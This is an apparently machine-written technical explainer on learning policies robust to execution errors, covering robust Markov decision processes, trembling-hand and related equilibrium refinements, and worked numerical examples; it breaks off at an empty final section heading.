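# Learning policies that withstand execution errors without a model of the perturbation

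## What does it mean for a policy to withstand errors in its own actions?

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state an agent can be in. The term is used in automated planning and in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Most methods for finding a good policy assume that the agent then does what the policy prescribes, but real machines do not always do so. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists control errors, gaps between a simulator and the real world, outside disturbances and deliberate attacks as reasons why the action that takes effect can differ from the one the policy chose. An action taken by mistake in place of the chosen one is called a tremble, after Reinhard Selten's "trembling hand" in game theory.

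*Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that can reach its target by flying close to some trees or by taking a path farther from them. Both paths work in still air. If wind can push the drone sideways, a single gust at the wrong moment can send it into the trees on the closer path, while the wider path leaves room for it to drift. Roughly, a policy that withstands errors is like one that takes the wider path. A precise definition depends on which errors can happen and how much one is willing to give up for protection against them.

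### Policies, returns and values

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. It has states, actions, a reward for each step, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The return is the sum of the rewards, often with a discount factor γ slightly below 1 so that later rewards count for less. The value V(s) of a policy is its expected return from state s. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and then following the policy.

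*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) includes an example small enough to solve by hand, a corridor of three cells, L, M and R. The agent can step left or right, and it earns 1 on entering R, where the episode effectively ends. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Stepping right from M therefore gives V(M) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V(M), so V(M) is about 0.976. The same reasoning gives a V(L) of about 0.857. Stepping left from M and acting optimally afterwards has a Q-value of about 0.79, so the best policy goes right. If steps always succeeded, V(M) would be 1 and V(L) would be 0.9.

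Ordinary planning accounts for the slips in this corridor because they are part of the transition function. A problem arises when the agent trains with one set of slip probabilities and then acts under another. Researchers call the environment assumed in training the nominal environment, and the policy's expected return there its nominal performance. A perturbation is any difference between the nominal environment and the conditions in which the policy is used.

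### Errors in actions, observations and dynamics

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than sixty tasks, distinguishes perturbations by where they enter. Sensor noise and delays corrupt what the agent observes. Malfunctions and inaccurate machinery alter an action before or during its execution. The environment's own dynamics can also differ from those in training, for instance because of wind or friction. The standard and robust learning algorithms tested on the benchmark often fell short on the harder tasks, even with errors at only one of these points.

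*Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) tests three kinds of disturbance on a pole balanced on a cart. A tap on the top of the pole disturbed the dynamics, an extra force on the cart's joint disturbed the action, and a false reading of position, angle and speeds disturbed the observation. A false reading that lasted two steps harmed none of the controllers, even when it was very large, but a strong enough two-step jolt to the action could bring the pole down. This is only one simple system, but it gives good reason not to assume that a result about one kind of error holds for another.

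Observation errors also pose a different mathematical problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) stress in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* that the true state is unchanged and only the agent's picture of it is wrong, as when a GPS places a car a few metres from its true position. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal deterministic policy. Zhang and colleagues constructed a three-state example with misreported states in which the policy that would be optimal with correct observations earns no reward, while random actions still earn some. They proved that under the worst misreporting a randomised policy can be better than every deterministic one, and that sometimes no policy based only on the current observation is best in every state.

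Action errors are kinder, because they can be rewritten as changes in the dynamics. Let err(a′ | s, a) be the probability that action a′ comes out when the agent in state s intends a. The transition probabilities that the agent really faces are then

P̃(s′ | s, a) = Σ over a′ of err(a′ | s, a) × P(s′ | s, a′),

and the same weighted average over a′ gives the reward. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Trembling-Hand Problem for LTLf Planning*, proved the corresponding result for worlds in which every action has a fixed outcome: the best strategy for the rewritten process is also the best strategy for the trembling agent, and the reverse. They place the mistake inside the agent, which instructs the wrong action, and distinguish this from a correct instruction that the environment carries out badly. The difference matters to an engineer who wants to repair the fault. It makes no difference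 to the formula.

Not every change in the dynamics can be rewritten as errors in the actions, because trembles can only produce outcomes that some available action produces. In the slippery corridor, a failed step leaves the agent in place. Neither "left" nor "right" does that from the middle cell on a dry floor, so no mixture of the two reproduces the slip, though adding a "stay" action would make this possible. Still, many changes in the dynamics do resemble action errors. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, observe that an unexpectedly heavy robot behaves much as if somebody were pushing against it, so preparing a policy for bad actions can also prepare it for some changes in the body it controls.

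### A choice between two routes

Suppose an agent must choose between two routes to the same goal. The short route pays 16 and includes four steps beside a drop. The long route pays 12, and slips there cost nothing. A fall gives a total return of −20. On each of the four exposed steps the agent trembles with probability e, independently of the other steps, and every tremble there means a fall. The agent gets past the drop with probability (1 − e)⁴, so the short route is worth

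16(1 − e)⁴ − 20(1 − (1 − e)⁴) = 36(1 − e)⁴ − 20.

| Tremble rate e | Short route | Long route | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | 12 | short |
| 1% | 14.58 | 12 | short |
| about 2.9% | 12 | 12 | equal |
| 5% | 9.32 | 12 | long |
| 10% | 3.62 | 12 | long |

The break-even rate is low because the penalty for a fall is so large. Compared with the long route, the short one gains 4 if the agent doesn't fall and loses 32 if it does, so it is worth taking only if the chance of a fall is below 4/36, or one in nine. Over four steps, that allows a chance of about 2.9% per step.

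No single policy is best at error rates of both 0% and 10%. Tossing a coin to choose the route doesn't help, because its expected value lies between the values of the two routes at every error rate. So anyone who picks a route is assuming something about the errors, even if they don't say so.

### Expected, worst-case and regret criteria

When the tremble rate is uncertain, one way to compare policies is to assign a probability to each possible rate and average each policy's expected return over those rates. If the rate is equally likely to be 0% or 5%, the short route has the higher average return, at 12.66. If it is equally likely to be 0% or 10%, the short route's average drops to 9.81 and the long route does better.

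The worst-case criterion ranks policies by their lowest expected return over an uncertainty set, the collection of errors or environments that the policy is meant to withstand. It doesn't require assigning probabilities to the members of that set. If the set covers error rates of up to 1%, the short route guarantees an expected return of 14.58 and is the better choice, but if it covers rates of up to 10%, that guarantee falls to 3.62. The criterion replaces an assumed distribution with an assumed boundary for the set, and the choice of route is just as sensitive to that boundary.

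Regret is the return a policy loses compared with the best policy for the perturbation that occurs. An agent that takes the long route and never slips has a regret of 4. Minimising the largest regret over the set penalises needless caution as well as recklessness.

These criteria can rank the same actions differently. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, one action reaches an outcome worth 10 with a probability somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9, and gets 0 otherwise. Another action reaches the same outcome with probability exactly 0.7. At the midpoint estimate of 0.75, the uncertain action has the higher expected value, 7.5 against 7. In the worst case its expected value is only 6, so the other action is better. The regret criterion favors the uncertain action, which can fall short of the other by at most 1, while the other can fall short by 2. More data about the average outcome would not settle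 which action is better, because the criteria measure different things.

### Robust Markov decision processes

The general form of worst-case planning is the robust Markov decision process, which replaces the one transition function with a set of them. In their tutorial, Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe it as a game: the agent picks actions, and an imaginary opponent by the name of nature picks transition probabilities from the set so as to make the return as low as possible. The equation for the value gains one minimisation:

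V(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ × min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) V(s′) }.

Here R(s, a) is the reward, and 𝒫(s, a) is the set of possible next-state distributions after action a in state s. A planner starts with rough values and applies the equation to every state repeatedly until the values converge.

One kind of set, the interval set, gives a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability. The inner minimum is then easy to find. Every successor state first gets its lower limit, and the remaining probability goes to the worst successor up to its upper limit, then to the next worst, until none is left. Other sets limit how far the whole distribution may move from the nominal one. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) uses a "robustness budget" of this kind, with one limit for transitions and another for rewards. The objective in *Post-Hoc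 Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is likewise the return in the worst member of a predefined set.

The set is called rectangular if nature's choices in different places are independent of each other. If the set is also convex (every mixture of two members is also a member), evaluating a policy takes polynomial time, and some deterministic policy without memory is optimal. If choices in different states constrain one another, evaluation is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method is known, and the best policy may need both memory and randomness.

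That convenience can greatly reduce return. Suppose a patch of ice lies beside only one of the four exposed steps, nobody knows which, and the tremble rate is 10% there and zero elsewhere. The agent falls with probability 0.1 wherever the ice is, so the short route is worth 36 × 0.9 − 20 = 12.4, slightly more than the long route. A rectangular set can't express the restriction to one icy step, so it has to allow ice at all four. The short route's worst case then drops to 3.62, and the agent takes the long route to avoid a situation that cannot occur.

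Tessler and colleagues argue that earlier work on transition probabilities left unclear where the uncertainty set comes from, and they propose action errors as a more natural starting point. If an adversary has a fixed probability of replacing the agent's action, the possible transitions and rewards form a convex, rectangular set. This action-robust decision process is therefore a special case of a robust decision process, and it requires choosing only a single probability instead of a family of distributions.

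### From a full distribution to nothing at all

Prior knowledge about errors can range from none to the full error distribution, which Yu and colleagues assume is known. In their illustration, an agent carries out its intended action with probability 0.9 and takes one of two other actions instead, with probabilities 0.04 and 0.06. These probabilities can vary with the state and the action. For example, their block-moving robot may pick up the wrong block or put it in the wrong place, but it makes no errors when it chooses to do nothing.

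With less information, we may know only the error rate. Tessler and colleagues fix the probability that something replaces the agent's action and let an adversary choose the replacement. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes the same kind of assumption. An agent that knows only the rate can end up choosing the worse route. Suppose that in the two-route example, half of all trembles push the agent away from the drop and do no harm. At a rate of 5%, the chance of a fall per step is then 2.5%, the short route is worth 12.53, and an agent that knows all this should take it. An agent that knows only the 5% and prepares for the worst has to count every tremble as a fall, so it values the short route at 9.32 and takes the long one.

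Weaker still is a set or a budget with no probabilities attached. Nie and colleagues let an adversary add a disturbance to every action, on the sole condition that no component of the action shifts by more than a bound ε. Grover and colleagues count disturbances instead, and ask how many it takes to make a strategy miss its goal; one tremble is enough on the short route. Their argument for counting is that an accurate probability model of errors may be hard to write down, that averages hide fragile decisions, and that an adversary free to interfere at every step is too pessimistic. *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (2017) treats disturbances in a similar spirit, as rare events with no assumed frequency or distribution. (A rate and a bound are not strictly comparable, it should be said. The rate limits how often an error happens and leaves its size open, and the bound does the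 opposite.)

Finally, the designer may leave the uncertainty set unspecified. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) studied a method that rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied and never perturbs the environment in training. They proved that it still protects against a certain set of changed dynamics. This uncertainty set results from the training, and nothing guarantees that it contains the errors the agent will meet.

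### What "without a model" leaves in place

A method can lack a model of the world, a model of the perturbation, or both, and the literature uses similar terms for all three cases. In reinforcement learning, "model-free" usually means that the learner has no transition function and learns from sampled experience, but it may still have a model of the errors. The method of Nie and colleagues, for example, is model-free but takes ε as an input. *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a "model-free setting" in which the learner sees only samples from the nominal environment, but the problem statement includes the uncertainty set around that environment. By contrast, Grover and colleagues use "unmodeled" for disturbances that have no probabilities, but their planner needs the world's transition function and a list of the disturbances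 possible in each state and where each one leads.

| Work | Knowledge of the world | Knowledge of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | known model | full distribution |
| Liu and colleagues | learned from experience | a rate |
| Nie and colleagues | learned from experience | a bound on size |
| Grover and colleagues | known or estimated model | possible disturbances, no probabilities |
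| Eysenbach and Levine | learned from experience | none supplied; a set follows from training |

The guarantee for changed dynamics in the last row, from Eysenbach and Levine, applies when the method trains on a modified, more pessimistic reward. Computing that reward can require some knowledge of the nominal dynamics.

Unperturbed training alone cannot supply the missing information. An agent that practises both routes without execution errors can learn that their rewards are 16 and 12 and, if it explores, that the drop gives a reward of −20. But it would collect the same data whether it was later going to slip on 1% of steps or on 10%, and the best route is different at those two rates.

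## What does the trembling hand mean in game theory?

Game theorists introduced trembles to fix a weakness of the Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. This condition only weakly restricts what a strategy does in situations that arise only when a player makes a mistake.

In *Sequential irrationality and Nash equilibrium refinements*, Farina (2021) illustrates the weakness with the card game Guess-the-Ace. A dealer shuffles a deck, and player 1 either quits or offers player 2 $1,000 for guessing correctly whether the top card is the ace of spades. Player 1 can only lose money by making the offer, so player 1 should quit. Player 2 then never has to guess, so any guess is compatible with a Nash equilibrium, even "it is the ace". If player 1 makes the offer by mistake, that guess earns about $19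 on average, while the opposite guess earns about $981.

Forbidding dominated actions solves the problem in Guess-the-Ace but not in a slightly longer version of the game. One action strictly dominates another if it does better whatever the other players do, and weakly dominates it if it never does worse and sometimes does better. In the longer version, player 1 may hand over the $1,000 even after a wrong guess. Guessing the ace is then no longer dominated, because player 1 might be generous only after that guess. Player 2 can justify a foolish guess by hoping for a second blunder by player 1.

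### Selten's perturbed games

Reinhard Selten's solution, published in 1975, makes every situation possible by requiring each player to give every action at least some small positive probability. An equilibrium of the original game is trembling-hand perfect if some sequence of Nash equilibria of these perturbed games approaches it as the minimum probabilities go to zero. Every finite game has at least one such equilibrium.

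Garrido-Merchán works through a game small enough to check by hand. The row player chooses a or b, the column player chooses c or d, and both receive the amount shown.

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1 | 0 |
| **b** | 1 | 1 |

The pairs (a, c), (b, c) and (b, d) are all Nash equilibria, and each has a payoff of 1. Suppose the column player means to play c but plays d by mistake 1% of the time. Action a then yields 0.99 on average, while b still yields 1.00, so the row player should abandon a. The same is true at any positive tremble rate, because b weakly dominates a. Likewise, the column player should abandon d because c weakly dominates it, so only (b, c) is trembling-hand perfect.

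### When some mistakes are likelier than others

Selten's definition allows the trembles to vanish in any proportion to one another, and the proportions can matter. Roger Myerson pointed out in 1978 that adding a strictly dominated action to a game can make a bad equilibrium perfect. For example, suppose the column player has a third action, e. The column player always loses 1 by playing e, and the row player gets 1 against it with a and nothing with b. A sensible column player would choose e only by mistake. If the column player trembles to e 1% of the time and to d only 0.1% of the time, a is worth 0.999 to the row player and b only 0.990. If both rates shrink to zero in this ratio, (a, c) is perfect under Selten's definition.

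Myerson's proper equilibrium excludes such cases by requiring worse mistakes to be much rarer. If one action is worse for a player than another, its probability may be at most ε times that of the better one, and ε goes to zero. Near (a, c), e is a worse mistake than d for the column player, so e has to be rarer, and the row player is better off with b again. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) uses probabilities in the proportions 1, ε and ε² for three actions ranked from best to worst. With ε at 1%, the probabilities are about 99%, 1% and 0.01%.

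Garrido-Merchán compares the two definitions with two ways that learning programs explore. Some programs occasionally pick an action uniformly at random, which resembles Selten's trembles. Others use a softmax rule, which makes an action less likely as its estimated value falls, as in Myerson's definition. An agent's real slips need not follow either pattern. A person may take more care when a mistake would be serious, but a worn motor slips just as often beside a drop as on open ground. So even an infinitesimal tremble involves a model of the perturbation, since somebody has to decide which errors are more likely.

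### Slips in single moves and in whole plans

In a game with several moves, a tremble could affect the whole plan or one move at a time. The normal form of a game lists each player's complete plans, and a normal-form tremble replaces the intended plan with another from the list. The extensive form is the game tree. An extensive-form tremble is more like a mechanical slip, because it changes a single move and leaves the player free to act sensibly afterwards.

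Ganzfried gives a one-player example, which is really a planning problem. The player can choose Out and receive 1, or choose In and then pick between G, which pays 1, and B, which pays 0. An infallible player has no reason to prefer Out to In followed by G. But if the player mistakenly picks B with probability q, In is worth only 1 − q. The extensive-form perfect equilibrium therefore selects Out, however small q becomes. A proper equilibrium of the normal form can select In, because the choice there is between complete plans, and "In, then G" pays as much as any other.

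In is also allowed under Eric van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium (1984). Its players make single-move trembles, but each player allows only for the future errors of others and assumes their own later moves will go as intended. The sequential equilibrium of David Kreps and Robert Wilson (1982) is weaker than both single-move concepts. It uses trembles only to determine what a player should believe after an unexpected move, and players then choose actions as if nobody trembled. This is enough in Guess-the-Ace, since player 2 must believe that the top card is the ace with probability 1/52, but not in the two-by-two game, where (a, c) remains a sequential equilibrium.

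In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, players allow for each other's mistakes but ignore the possibility of their own. Jean-François Mertens defended preferring this concept in 1995 with a voting game. Two players, Ann and Ben, vote in secret on which of them will do an easy task, and each earns 1 if the task goes well. If both name the same person, that person does it. If each votes for themselves, a coin toss decides, and if each votes for the other, an outsider does the task without fail. As long as Ann will do the task correctly, she never loses by voting for herself, and she gains if Ben might be careless. The same is true of Ben, so in a quasi-perfect equilibrium both vote for themselves.

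Extensive-form perfection leads at least one of them to vote for the other. Suppose that Ann would botch the task 2% of the time and Ben 1%, and that Ben votes for himself. If Ann votes for herself too, the coin toss gives a 98.5% chance of success, but if she votes for Ben the chance is 99%. She still prefers to vote for Ben as both rates shrink in proportion. She adopts a weakly dominated strategy because of errors that are supposed to be negligible, and the result depends on both players agreeing about who is clumsier. Mertens concluded that the "quasi" concept was "far superior to the original unqualified perfection itself", and *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines* (Farina and Sandholm, 2021) reports that the consensus in the literature agrees with him.

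This is a good objection if trembles are only a device for choosing among equilibria. But if Ann actually botches 2% of her tasks, she is right to leave this one to Ben. Quasi-perfection is likewise a poor guide for an unreliable robot, which has to allow for its own slips above all. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, also trace the concept's difficulties to the fact that it ignores a player's own slips.

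An equilibrium can be extensive-form perfect without being quasi-perfect, or quasi-perfect without being extensive-form perfect, according to *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014). Extensive-form perfection is also incomparable with both the perfect and the proper equilibria of the normal form, according to *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025).

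### Computing the limit

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and a linear program (maximising a linear function under linear constraints) can find a Nash equilibrium. Minimum probabilities only add linear constraints. Farina and Gatti (2016) proved in *Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium Computation in Two-Player Games* that linear programming also finds an exact extensive-form perfect equilibrium in polynomial time. When the game is not zero-sum, the problem is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, and nobody knows an efficient method for either.

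The limit makes the computation awkward, because solving the game at one small ε doesn't prove that the answer would stay the same at smaller values. Farina describes a practical procedure that he published with Gatti and Sandholm in 2018:

1. Choose a small ε and solve the linear program.
2. Take the basis of the solution, the subset of variables that determines it, and test whether the same basis stays optimal for every smaller positive ε.
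3. If it does, compute the limit from it. If it doesn't, divide ε by, for example, 1,000 and start again.

This is three to four orders of magnitude faster than calculating a provably small enough ε in advance.

The minimum probabilities for trembles must also be chosen carefully. The usual method for quasi-perfect equilibria sets a minimum for each sequence of a player's own moves, ε for one move, ε² for two, and so on. A minimum of ε for every sequence would also send play into every part of the tree, but it can make a player choose badly there. Farina and Sandholm give an example in which a player has a bad first move that can lead to a choice between a follow-up with a payoff of 1 and another with a payoff of −2. To make the bad first move as rarely as the rules permit, the player gives each of the two sequences a probability of exactly ε. After that move, the player then picks the losing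 follow-up half the time, however small ε gets.

Linear programming becomes too slow for large games, so poker programs commonly use counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays itself repeatedly and, at each decision point, shifts probability towards the actions that would have done better. *Regret Minimization in Behaviorally-Constrained Zero-Sum Games* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2017) adapted this method to perturbed games. The adapted version converged about as fast as the standard algorithms and played orders of magnitude better in rarely visited parts of the game tree. *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2017), by the same researchers, also uses a small fixed minimum probability.

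Choosing that minimum involves a compromise. If every action has a minimum probability of 0.001, a situation that takes four mistakes to reach may come up once in a trillion games, and the program learns almost nothing about it. A large minimum avoids this but makes the players keep making many mistakes. Ren, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium*, measured both effects on small versions of poker, Goofspiel and liar's dice. With a minimum of 0.1, play at individual decision points improved quickly, but the strategy as a whole remained easy to exploit. With 0.001, play at the worst decision point did not improve at all in one version of Goofspiel. The best fixed compromise was 0.01. Their own algorithm did better than the fixed values. It typically starts at 0.1 and lowers the minimum each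 time the largest possible gain at any single decision point falls below a threshold. The earlier *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria* (2022) adds a regularising term to the learning rule and shrinks this term to zero faster than the trembles.

Ganzfried's November 2026 paper gives the first exact polynomial-time algorithm for computing proper equilibria of the extensive form in two-player zero-sum games. ChatGPT played a substantial part in developing the paper's theorem and proof. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the algorithm is fast in practice, and no one has yet written an efficient implementation.

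### Machines against fallible opponents

Most of this computational work is meant to exploit opponents' mistakes. A Nash strategy for a zero-sum game guarantees the value of the game, but Farina and colleagues warn that it may give back everything gained from an opponent's error. Because a poker program makes no slips, Farina and Sandholm proposed a one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium in which only the opponent trembles. In this version, ε appears only in the objective function and not in the constraints, which makes the linear program easier to solve and numerically more stable. Farina and Sandholm timed the computation of player 1's strategy on several games, including the end of a real hand from the match in which the program Libratus beat leading poker professionals.

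| Game | One-sided quasi-perfect | Quasi-perfect | Extensive-form perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, 13 ranks | 8.4 s | 42.7 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Liar's dice | 26.9 s | 2 min 18 s | 11 min 2 s |
| Poker endgame | 19 min 36 s | failed | failed |

The endgame has more than 21 million possible endings. The failures came from numerical instability. Even the one-sided refinement took ten to a hundred times as long to compute as an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

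Farina and Sandholm tested refined strategies against the unfinished strategies that a self-play algorithm produces on its way to equilibrium. The refined strategies usually won more against these opponents than unrefined strategies from two commercial solvers did, although in liar's dice an unrefined strategy sometimes did better. The tests included no human players, so the benefit against real human errors is still a conjecture. Farina and Sandholm also advise against using the concept outside zero-sum games, because if only one side trembles, an equilibrium there can rest on a threat that would hurt the player who carried it out.

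Other refinements restrict the trembles in different ways. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) considers only mistakes in actions that the other player can see. *Quasi-Perfect Stackelberg Equilibrium* (Marchesi, Farina and colleagues, 2019) covers games in which a leader commits to a strategy first, as in security planning, and finds approximate solutions for games with thousands of nodes. *Trembling-Hand Perfection in Mean Field Games* (2026) extends the idea to very large populations, in which the individual responds optimally to a crowd whose behaviour contains errors.

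A few well-placed trembles can help. Programs for large card games often compute a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, then improve it during play by solving the part that remains. To do this safely, they solve an auxiliary game in which the opponent first decides whether to play on or take a default payoff. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, found that different equilibria of this auxiliary game can lead to very different results in the real one. In their example, the rough strategy forfeits half the time, although forfeiting is always a mistake. An opponent who takes the default payoff never encounters the forfeits, so they can be part of an equilibrium of the auxiliary game. Making the opponent tremble only at the first decision cut exploitability, the most that a perfect opponent could gain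 against the strategy, by more than half in some cases.

### Vanishing and fixed trembles

Vanishing trembles can break ties and settle what to do in situations that should never arise, but they cannot overturn a strict advantage. A strategy's expected return changes continuously with the tremble probabilities, so an action that is strictly better than another when nobody errs remains better when trembles are sufficiently rare, and the limit depends only on these very rare trembles.

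In the two-route example, the value of the short route approaches 16 as the tremble rate goes to zero, which is higher than the long route's 12. An agent that slips on 5% of its steps would do better on the long route, but no refinement of Nash equilibrium can select it, because the short route is the only Nash equilibrium in this single-agent problem. If the long route were also worth 16, only the long route would be extensive-form perfect, since any positive tremble rate makes the short route worse. Both routes would be quasi-perfect, because quasi-perfection does not account for the agent's own slips.

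An algorithm that starts with a high tremble rate and reduces it would change its answer along the way. It would prefer the long route at rates of 10% and 5%, then switch to the short route at 2.5% and keep it at all lower rates.

The two-by-two game makes vanishing trembles look more useful than they are, because b is better than a at every positive tremble rate, so the advice to play b is as good at 10% as in the limit. Garrido-Merchán classes the link between trembling-hand perfection and robustness to execution noise as a structural analogy, the weakest of his three grades of correspondence. He notes that with one agent, the concept reduces to the ordinary optimal policy.

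Protecting against real slips requires a tremble rate that stays above zero, which perturbed games allow. Farina and Gatti point out that their algorithms also find equilibria for players who cannot fully control their moves, if the execution uncertainty is given. For example, giving each of three actions a minimum probability of 1% is equivalent to letting the player choose an intended action, which is then played 98% of the time, while each of the other two is played 1% of the time. This is a simple case of the error distribution err(a′ | s, a), and a designer can set the minimums from measured slip frequencies.

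Farina and Sandholm criticise regret-minimisation methods that solve a game at one fixed error rate ε, because these methods are not guaranteed to approach a true perfect or quasi-perfect equilibrium. But an agent that really slips at that rate needs the solution for that ε.

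## How should an agent choose actions if it knows how often it slips?

An agent that knows how often it slips, and what it tends to do instead, can treat a slip like any other chance event. This gives it an ordinary but larger planning problem. Yu and colleagues solve this problem for agents whose goals concern a whole sequence of events. They write the goals in linear temporal logic on finite traces, a formal language with operators such as "next", "eventually", "always" and "until". For example, a builder's goal might be to eventually put on a roof, but not until the base is down. The agent collects no rewards along the way and only maximizes the probability of meeting the goal.

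### Planning with a known error distribution

For worlds in which every action has a fixed outcome, the method has four steps:

1. Write down the error distribution err(s, a) for each state s and intended action a, such as the 0.9, 0.04 and 0.06 of the earlier example.
2. Build the equivalent Markov decision process by adding together the probabilities of all actions that lead to the same state. If both mistakes in the example lead to the same state, the agent lands there with probability 0.10.
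3. Translate the goal into a finite automaton, a small machine that reads events one at a time and records progress. Pair every state of the world with every state of the automaton.
4. Find the strategy with the best chance of reaching a pair in which the goal has been met. Value iteration does this by repeatedly recalculating each pair's probability of success from those of the pairs that can follow it.

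Suppose a robot has to lay a base before it puts on a roof. When it tries to lay the base, it succeeds with probability 0.9, does nothing with probability 0.04, and puts the roof on too early with probability 0.06, which makes the goal unreachable. Once the base is down, the robot can repair any mistake, so success is certain. The probability V of success from the start therefore satisfies V = 0.9 × 1 + 0.04 × V + 0.06 × 0, which gives V = 0.9375. Value iteration starting from V = 0 gives 0.9, 0.936 and 0.93744 in its first three rounds.

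The automaton is needed because the blocks alone may not show whether the goal can still be achieved. A finished arch looks the same whether the base or the roof was placed first. The automaton tracks the part of the history that the goal depends on, so the strategy doesn't need the full history.

### When the environment also interferes

A robot may share its workspace with a person who moves the blocks around. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on what this person will do, so Yu and colleagues treat the person as an adversary and keep the robot's own slips random. The result is a Markov decision process with set-valued transitions. Chance decides which action comes out, and the environment then picks the next state from the set of states that this action allows. The equation for the highest guaranteed probability of success is

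V(s) = max over a of Σ over a′ of err(a′ | s, a) × min over s′ in F(s, a′) of V(s′),

where F(s, a′) is the set of states that can follow action a′. Suppose the intended action comes out with probability 0.9, and the person can then choose between a state with a success probability of 0.95 and one with 0.80. A slip, with probability 0.1, always leads to a state with 0.50. The intended action is then worth 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.77.

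This is a robust decision process with set-valued transitions, which makes planning simpler. In the general case, nature chooses a probability distribution, and the planner has to solve a small optimisation problem for every state and action in every round. Here the planner only has to look up the lowest value in each set.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on a robot that builds an arch from two to six blocks while a person interferes. They limited how many times the person could move a block, because endless interference can prevent the robot from finishing. A naive encoding of five blocks allows 2³⁰ states, more than a billion. Almost all are physically impossible, with one block in two places or two blocks in the same place. The program avoids listing them all by adding one block at a time and discarding impossible arrangements at each stage. The results for five blocks, on a laptop,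 were as follows.

| Human moves allowed | States | Transitions | Time to build the model | Time to find the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,724 | 5,324 | 3.2 s | 45.8 s |
| 5 | 2,586 | 7,986 | 7.0 s | 132.4 s |
| 8 | 3,879 | 11,979 | 15.8 s | 347.0 s |

Each extra human move adds 431 states. The time to find a strategy grows faster than the number of states, because the bound on the computation rises with the square of that number. In a sample run, the robot tried to put a blue block in the base but dropped it in the wrong place. The person then put a red block where the blue one belonged. The robot removed the red block and finished the arch.

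The experiments measure computing time and show that the calculation is feasible for problems of this size. They don't compare the robot's success with that of a planner that ignores slips.

### Choosing a single action

Many agents have no complete plan but only a table or a neural network that estimates Q-values. They could still allow for slips at the moment of choice. An agent that intends a will get Q(s, a′) if a′ comes out, so the expected value of intending a is

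Σ over a′ of err(a′ | s, a) × Q(s, a′).

"Trembling-hand decoding" could be a name for choosing the action with the highest score of this kind, using Q-values that also allow for later slips. In language models, "decoding" means turning a model's scores into a choice of words. "Trembling-hand decoding" isn't the name of an established algorithm.

Accounting for slips often doesn't change which action the agent should intend. If the intended action takes effect with probability 1 − e, and otherwise a fixed rule picks the action without regard to the intention, then the score for intending action a in state s is (1 − e) × Q(s, a) plus a term that is the same for every a. Multiplying all the Q-values by the same positive number and adding the same constant doesn't change their order, so the action with the highest Q-value is still the best one to intend. *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement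 Learning Revisited* (Shani, Efroni and Mannor, 2018) proves this relation for the optimal Q-functions of an agent with such slips. The argument holds even if the slip rate varies from state to state or the fixed rule picks the worst action. It also covers an agent that slips to one of the other actions at random, as long as the intended action remains the most likely.

The Q-values must account for later slips, though. In the two-route example, suppose the agent slips 5% of the time, including at the fork, where a slip puts it on the other route. Without slips, the short route is worth 16 and the long one 12. If the agent uses these values and allows only for a slip at the fork, intending the short route scores 15.8 and intending the long one scores 12.2, so it chooses the short route. This calculation leaves out the risk of slipping during the four steps beside the drop. When the Q-values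 include that risk, the short route is worth only 9.32, the scores become 9.45 and 11.87, and the agent chooses the long route.

If errors depend on which action the agent attempts, the action with the highest Q-value may be the wrong one to attempt. For example, suppose three buttons in a row have Q-values of 8, 10 and −20, and the agent's finger lands one button too far to the right 10% of the time. Aiming for the middle button is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, while aiming for the left one is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.2. The agent should therefore aim for the left button, even though pressing the middle one is better. This holds for any slip rate above 6.25%. If the finger instead landed on a random button 10% of the time, regardless of the agent's aim, aiming for the middle button would be better, with a value of 8.93 compared with 7.13 for the left.

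Unequal slip rates can have the same effect. Yu and colleagues' block-moving robot never errs when it chooses to do nothing, so waiting can be better even when a well-executed move would be worth slightly more. An agent that knows only its average slip rate can't make either correction.

### Learning beside a cliff

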